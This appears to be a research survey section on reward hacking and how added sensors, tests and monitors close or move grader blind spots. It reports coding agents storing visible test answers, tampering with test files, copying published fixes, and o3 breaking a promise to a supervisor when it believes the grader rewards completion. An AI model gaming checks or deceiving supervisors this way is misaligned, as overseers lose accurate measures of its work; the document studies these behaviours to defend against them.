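Designers can use a force reading as a condition on another score instead of averaging the two. Bora's humanoid, for example, earned reward for the height of its foot only while the force on that foot was below 1 newton. For the hand that hovered in front of an object, the designers could require both a high camera score and a grip registered by the fingers before counting a grasp, so that hovering would earn nothing.

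The hand could still pass both the camera and force-sensor checks by pressing its fingers against each other in front of the object, so the gap would have moved. Fingertip sensors that distinguish the object's surface from another finger would prevent this too, but only retraining the robot could show what it would learn next.

### Cameras for the policy

Many studies of additional cameras change what the robot sees, not what the grader sees. In *UniviewVLA*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built six simulated tasks that hid something important from the robot's two standard cameras. Adding a third camera raised the average success rate from 40.0% to 66.3%. On the hardest task, where the robot could barely see a switch, success rose from 4% to 16%.

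The robots learned from human demonstrations instead of a reward, so these figures do not show whether adding cameras closes a reward's blind spots or only moves them. Giving the policy a third camera does not change the grader's blind spots.

Xu and colleagues did even better without the third camera, reaching 73.3% with a model that used only images from the two standard cameras to predict what other cameras would show. Such predictions can help a policy use the information it already has, but they couldn't remove a grader's blind spot, because two states that produce the same images and the same history would also produce the same predictions.

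### Test suites as sensors

For an agent that writes software, tests serve as the sensors. The state includes the program's behaviour on every possible input, and each test measures that behaviour on one input. Two programs are aliased if they give the same result on every test. A reward given only when all the tests pass is the minimum of the test results, while a reward for the fraction of tests passed is their average.

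Adding tests helps the grader distinguish programs that earlier tests scored the same. But if the agent can read the tests, it can write a program that stores the expected answer to each, and adding more tests won't make that program fail because the agent can store those answers too. To catch it, the grader needs inputs that the agent hasn't seen.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, each with visible tests that checked one feature at a time and hidden tests that combined the same features. One agent, asked to write a compiler that translates C programs into machine instructions, instead ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a table of about 2,900 lines. The resulting program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler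 that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search program discarded it because it scored lower on the visible tests.

Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, the agents wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces didn't work together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones.

Zhao and colleagues then added visible tests that combined features. The difference between visible and hidden pass rates fell from 35 to 9 percentage points on the database task, rose by 25 points on the compiler task, and barely changed on several others. The researchers suggest that the new tests help an agent that could already combine the features but had no incentive to do so, and can do harm when the combinations are hard to get right.

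A smaller difference between the visible and hidden scores doesn't prove that the program improved. Suppose half of the visible tests now combine features, and the database program from the example above passes 35% of those, the same rate as on the hidden tests. Its visible score falls from 100% to 67.5%, and the difference shrinks from 65 to 32.5 points without any change to the code. The hidden pass rate is a better measure of improvement because the hidden tests stayed the same.

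The database result shows a partly closed gap at best. The compiler result doesn't show a relocated gap, because Zhao and colleagues didn't identify a new exploit that replaced the old one. They also didn't train any models. Their agents revised code against the tests, so the study shows what searching for a high score can produce, but not what reinforcement learning would reinforce.

### Training on a larger test suite

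*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* compared two rewards by training the same small models on the same 250 short programming tasks with each. One reward used the benchmark's original tests, about three per task. The other replaced them with about 105 automatically generated tests per task.

The larger suite reduced reward inflation by 8.37 percentage points, but the model trained on it scored only 0.20 points higher on new tasks than the model trained on the original tests. Based on the statistical analysis, a difference of more than 0.75 points is unlikely. The model trained on the original tests had apparently learned no exploit for the new tests to remove, so the larger suite neither closed a gap nor relocated one. Larger models or longer training might give a different result.

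Before training, the researchers sampled 16 programs per task from the starting model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the generated ones. Across tasks, this count predicted wrongly rewarded programs during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. A designer could use it to decide which tasks need better tests.

The larger suite was not a perfect reference either. The study examined all 2,821 programs that one model had been rewarded for but that the generated tests rejected, and confirmed real errors in about 48% of them. Some of the others failed because of quirks in the tests.

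Adding tests to a suite, like requiring more cameras to agree, raises the chance of rejecting a correct result. If each test has an independent 0.1% chance of rejecting a correct program, three tests reject 0.3% of correct programs and 100 tests reject about 10%. In practice, a faulty test often rejects the same correct solution every time, so the error doesn't average out over more attempts.

*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes generated tests that exposed wrong programs but also rejected verified-correct ones, because the tests used inputs outside the task's specification. The remedy was to run each new test on programs known to be correct, remove the tests that failed too many of them, and exclude a task from training if its remaining tests still rejected too many correct programs.

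Both types of error can damage training. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) mixed faulty problems into a model's training data. Problems whose tests rejected correct code, or might do so, made the model stop improving early. Problems whose tests accepted wrong code led to a sudden drop in accuracy partway through training. The experiment didn't repair the tests of an already trained model, so it can't show whether repairs would close a gap or move it elsewhere.

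Rewarding the fraction of tests passed reduces the effect of a faulty test, but it also rewards tricks that pass only some of the tests. *X-Coder* (2026) used this kind of reward and reviewed 700 of the trained model's attempts at competition problems. It found a hacking pattern in 60, usually answers to the problem statement's sample tests written directly into the code. Of those 60, 59 failed every hidden test, and the other also contained a correct general solution. The hidden tests kept the trick from inflating the benchmark score, but the trained model still used it. Without a hacking rate from before training, this result can't be counted as either closing the gap in the reward or moving it elsewhere.

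### Recording how the agent reached its answer

Tests can't detect some exploits because the finished code shows no sign of them. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes agents that were supposed to repair a fault in a public software project. Some downloaded the project's published fix instead. The copied code can be entirely correct, so it passes hidden tests as well as visible ones. If the designers want the agent to learn to find the fault itself, adding more tests won't distinguish these attempts from honest ones, but logging the agent's commands will.

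The Qwen Team examined such logs in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). They had already removed later versions of the code from each project's history and disabled network access for tasks that didn't need it. Their model passed the tests in 60.0% of all attempts. The rate was lower, 56.6%, for attempts that searched the project's history, which suggests that cleaning the history had worked. But attempts that retrieved a ready-made solution passed 72.3% of the time, so training would still tend to reinforce that behaviour. These are correlations, and they may arise partly because an agent uses different methods on easy and hard tasks.

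The team then added a judge that filtered out badly specified tasks and a monitor that checked the agent's actions. Across three benchmarks, the share of tasks solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share solved cleanly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. If the two shares add up to the total pass rate, that total fell from about 69% to 61%, so a developer who tracked only test passes would have concluded that the changes made the system worse.

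This is strong evidence that the gap was closed for the kinds of cheating the team looked for. The evidence would be stronger if the team had counted the cheating with a measurement held out from training. A learned monitor can have blind spots, and training against it can favour behaviour it misses.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task whose true reward they could calculate exactly. A model had to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression equal to a target. It received two files, one with the puzzle and one with the test, and could change both. The measured reward was whether the test passed. The true reward, which the researchers withheld from training, was whether the expression solved the original puzzle.

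Only two of eight models learned to tamper with the files when they went straight into reinforcement learning. The researchers then trained models on about 15,600 example solutions from a stronger model, 1.2% of which contained tampering, before starting reinforcement learning. One of these models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ended up tampering in 96% of its attempts. Among its programs that passed the visible tests in HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, the share that exploited those tests also rose, from 3% before any of this training to 38% after it. After the training, the model exploited the HumanEval tests by writing their answers into its code instead of altering the test file.

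The repair most like a new sensor was a penalty for tampering. In this task, a simple comparison of the files before and after each attempt detects every exploit. A pass obtained by tampering earned 1 − p instead of 1, where p was 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Tampering fell below 20% of attempts, and the share of puzzles the model truly solved kept rising. The penalty reduced the exploit rate from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode, a harder set of problems.

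The gap therefore mostly closed, and the exploits on other tasks also fell. Some tampering remained, possibly because the penalty was too small. Even at p = 0.75, a tampered pass earns 0.25, more than an honest attempt earns on average at any puzzle the model solves less than a quarter of the time.

Two other repairs show why a lower exploit rate isn't enough. Adding a strict instruction not to change the tests also suppressed tampering, but the model stopped solving puzzles. Removing the tampered examples before the first stage of training kept tampering near zero and produced the highest true reward, about 0.78, without any change to the measured reward. The blind spot remained, but the model no longer started with a habit of tampering that training could amplify.

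Khalifa and colleagues also warn that a program that passes visible tests but fails hidden ones isn't necessarily an exploit, since an ordinary mistake can have the same result. They used a language model to check programs for stored answers, and its labels agreed moderately to substantially with those of human readers.

### Models that learn what the grader wants

A model that has learned to work out what its grader rewards can adapt to an added test without trial and error. It can stop an exploit when it expects a check and resume it otherwise.

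Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that does what its grader rewards behaves the same as one that does what its developers want, whenever those are the same. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of each model on different sets of invented documents, such as articles and memos. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The documents described only the preferences, not how an AI system should respond to them.

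Each copy then received a coding task that it could finish only by using a certain editing tool, but it had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool. The researchers compared an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from one run of reinforcement learning without safety training. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes grader rewards completion | Believes grader rewards honesty | Difference |
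|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

By the late stage, whether the model kept its promise depended mostly on what it believed the grader rewarded. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern. On coding style, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users and developers, while its choices between users and developers changed little.

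Training that rewards exploits seems to strengthen this tendency. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to pass coding tasks by editing the tests. Changing its beliefs about the grader's preferred style shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points, versus 33 for the original model. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something broader than that one exploit.

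If a designer adds a check for broken promises and the late version of o3 learns of it, the rate of broken promises could fall to something like 9%, and the training score would suggest that the gap had closed. The rate might still be much higher wherever the model predicts that the grader rewards only finished work. Training on a wider range of tasks may not help, because a model that predicts its grader correctly earns full reward on every task. A held-out measurement would have to resemble ordinary use closely enough that the model doesn't treat it as another grader.

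Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs rather than its sensors, and they did not retrain it on a repaired reward. Their result therefore does not show a gap closing or moving, though it identifies a way for a gap to move without further training. The evidence for growth during training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. The method also depends on the model believing the invented documents, which more capable models may not do.
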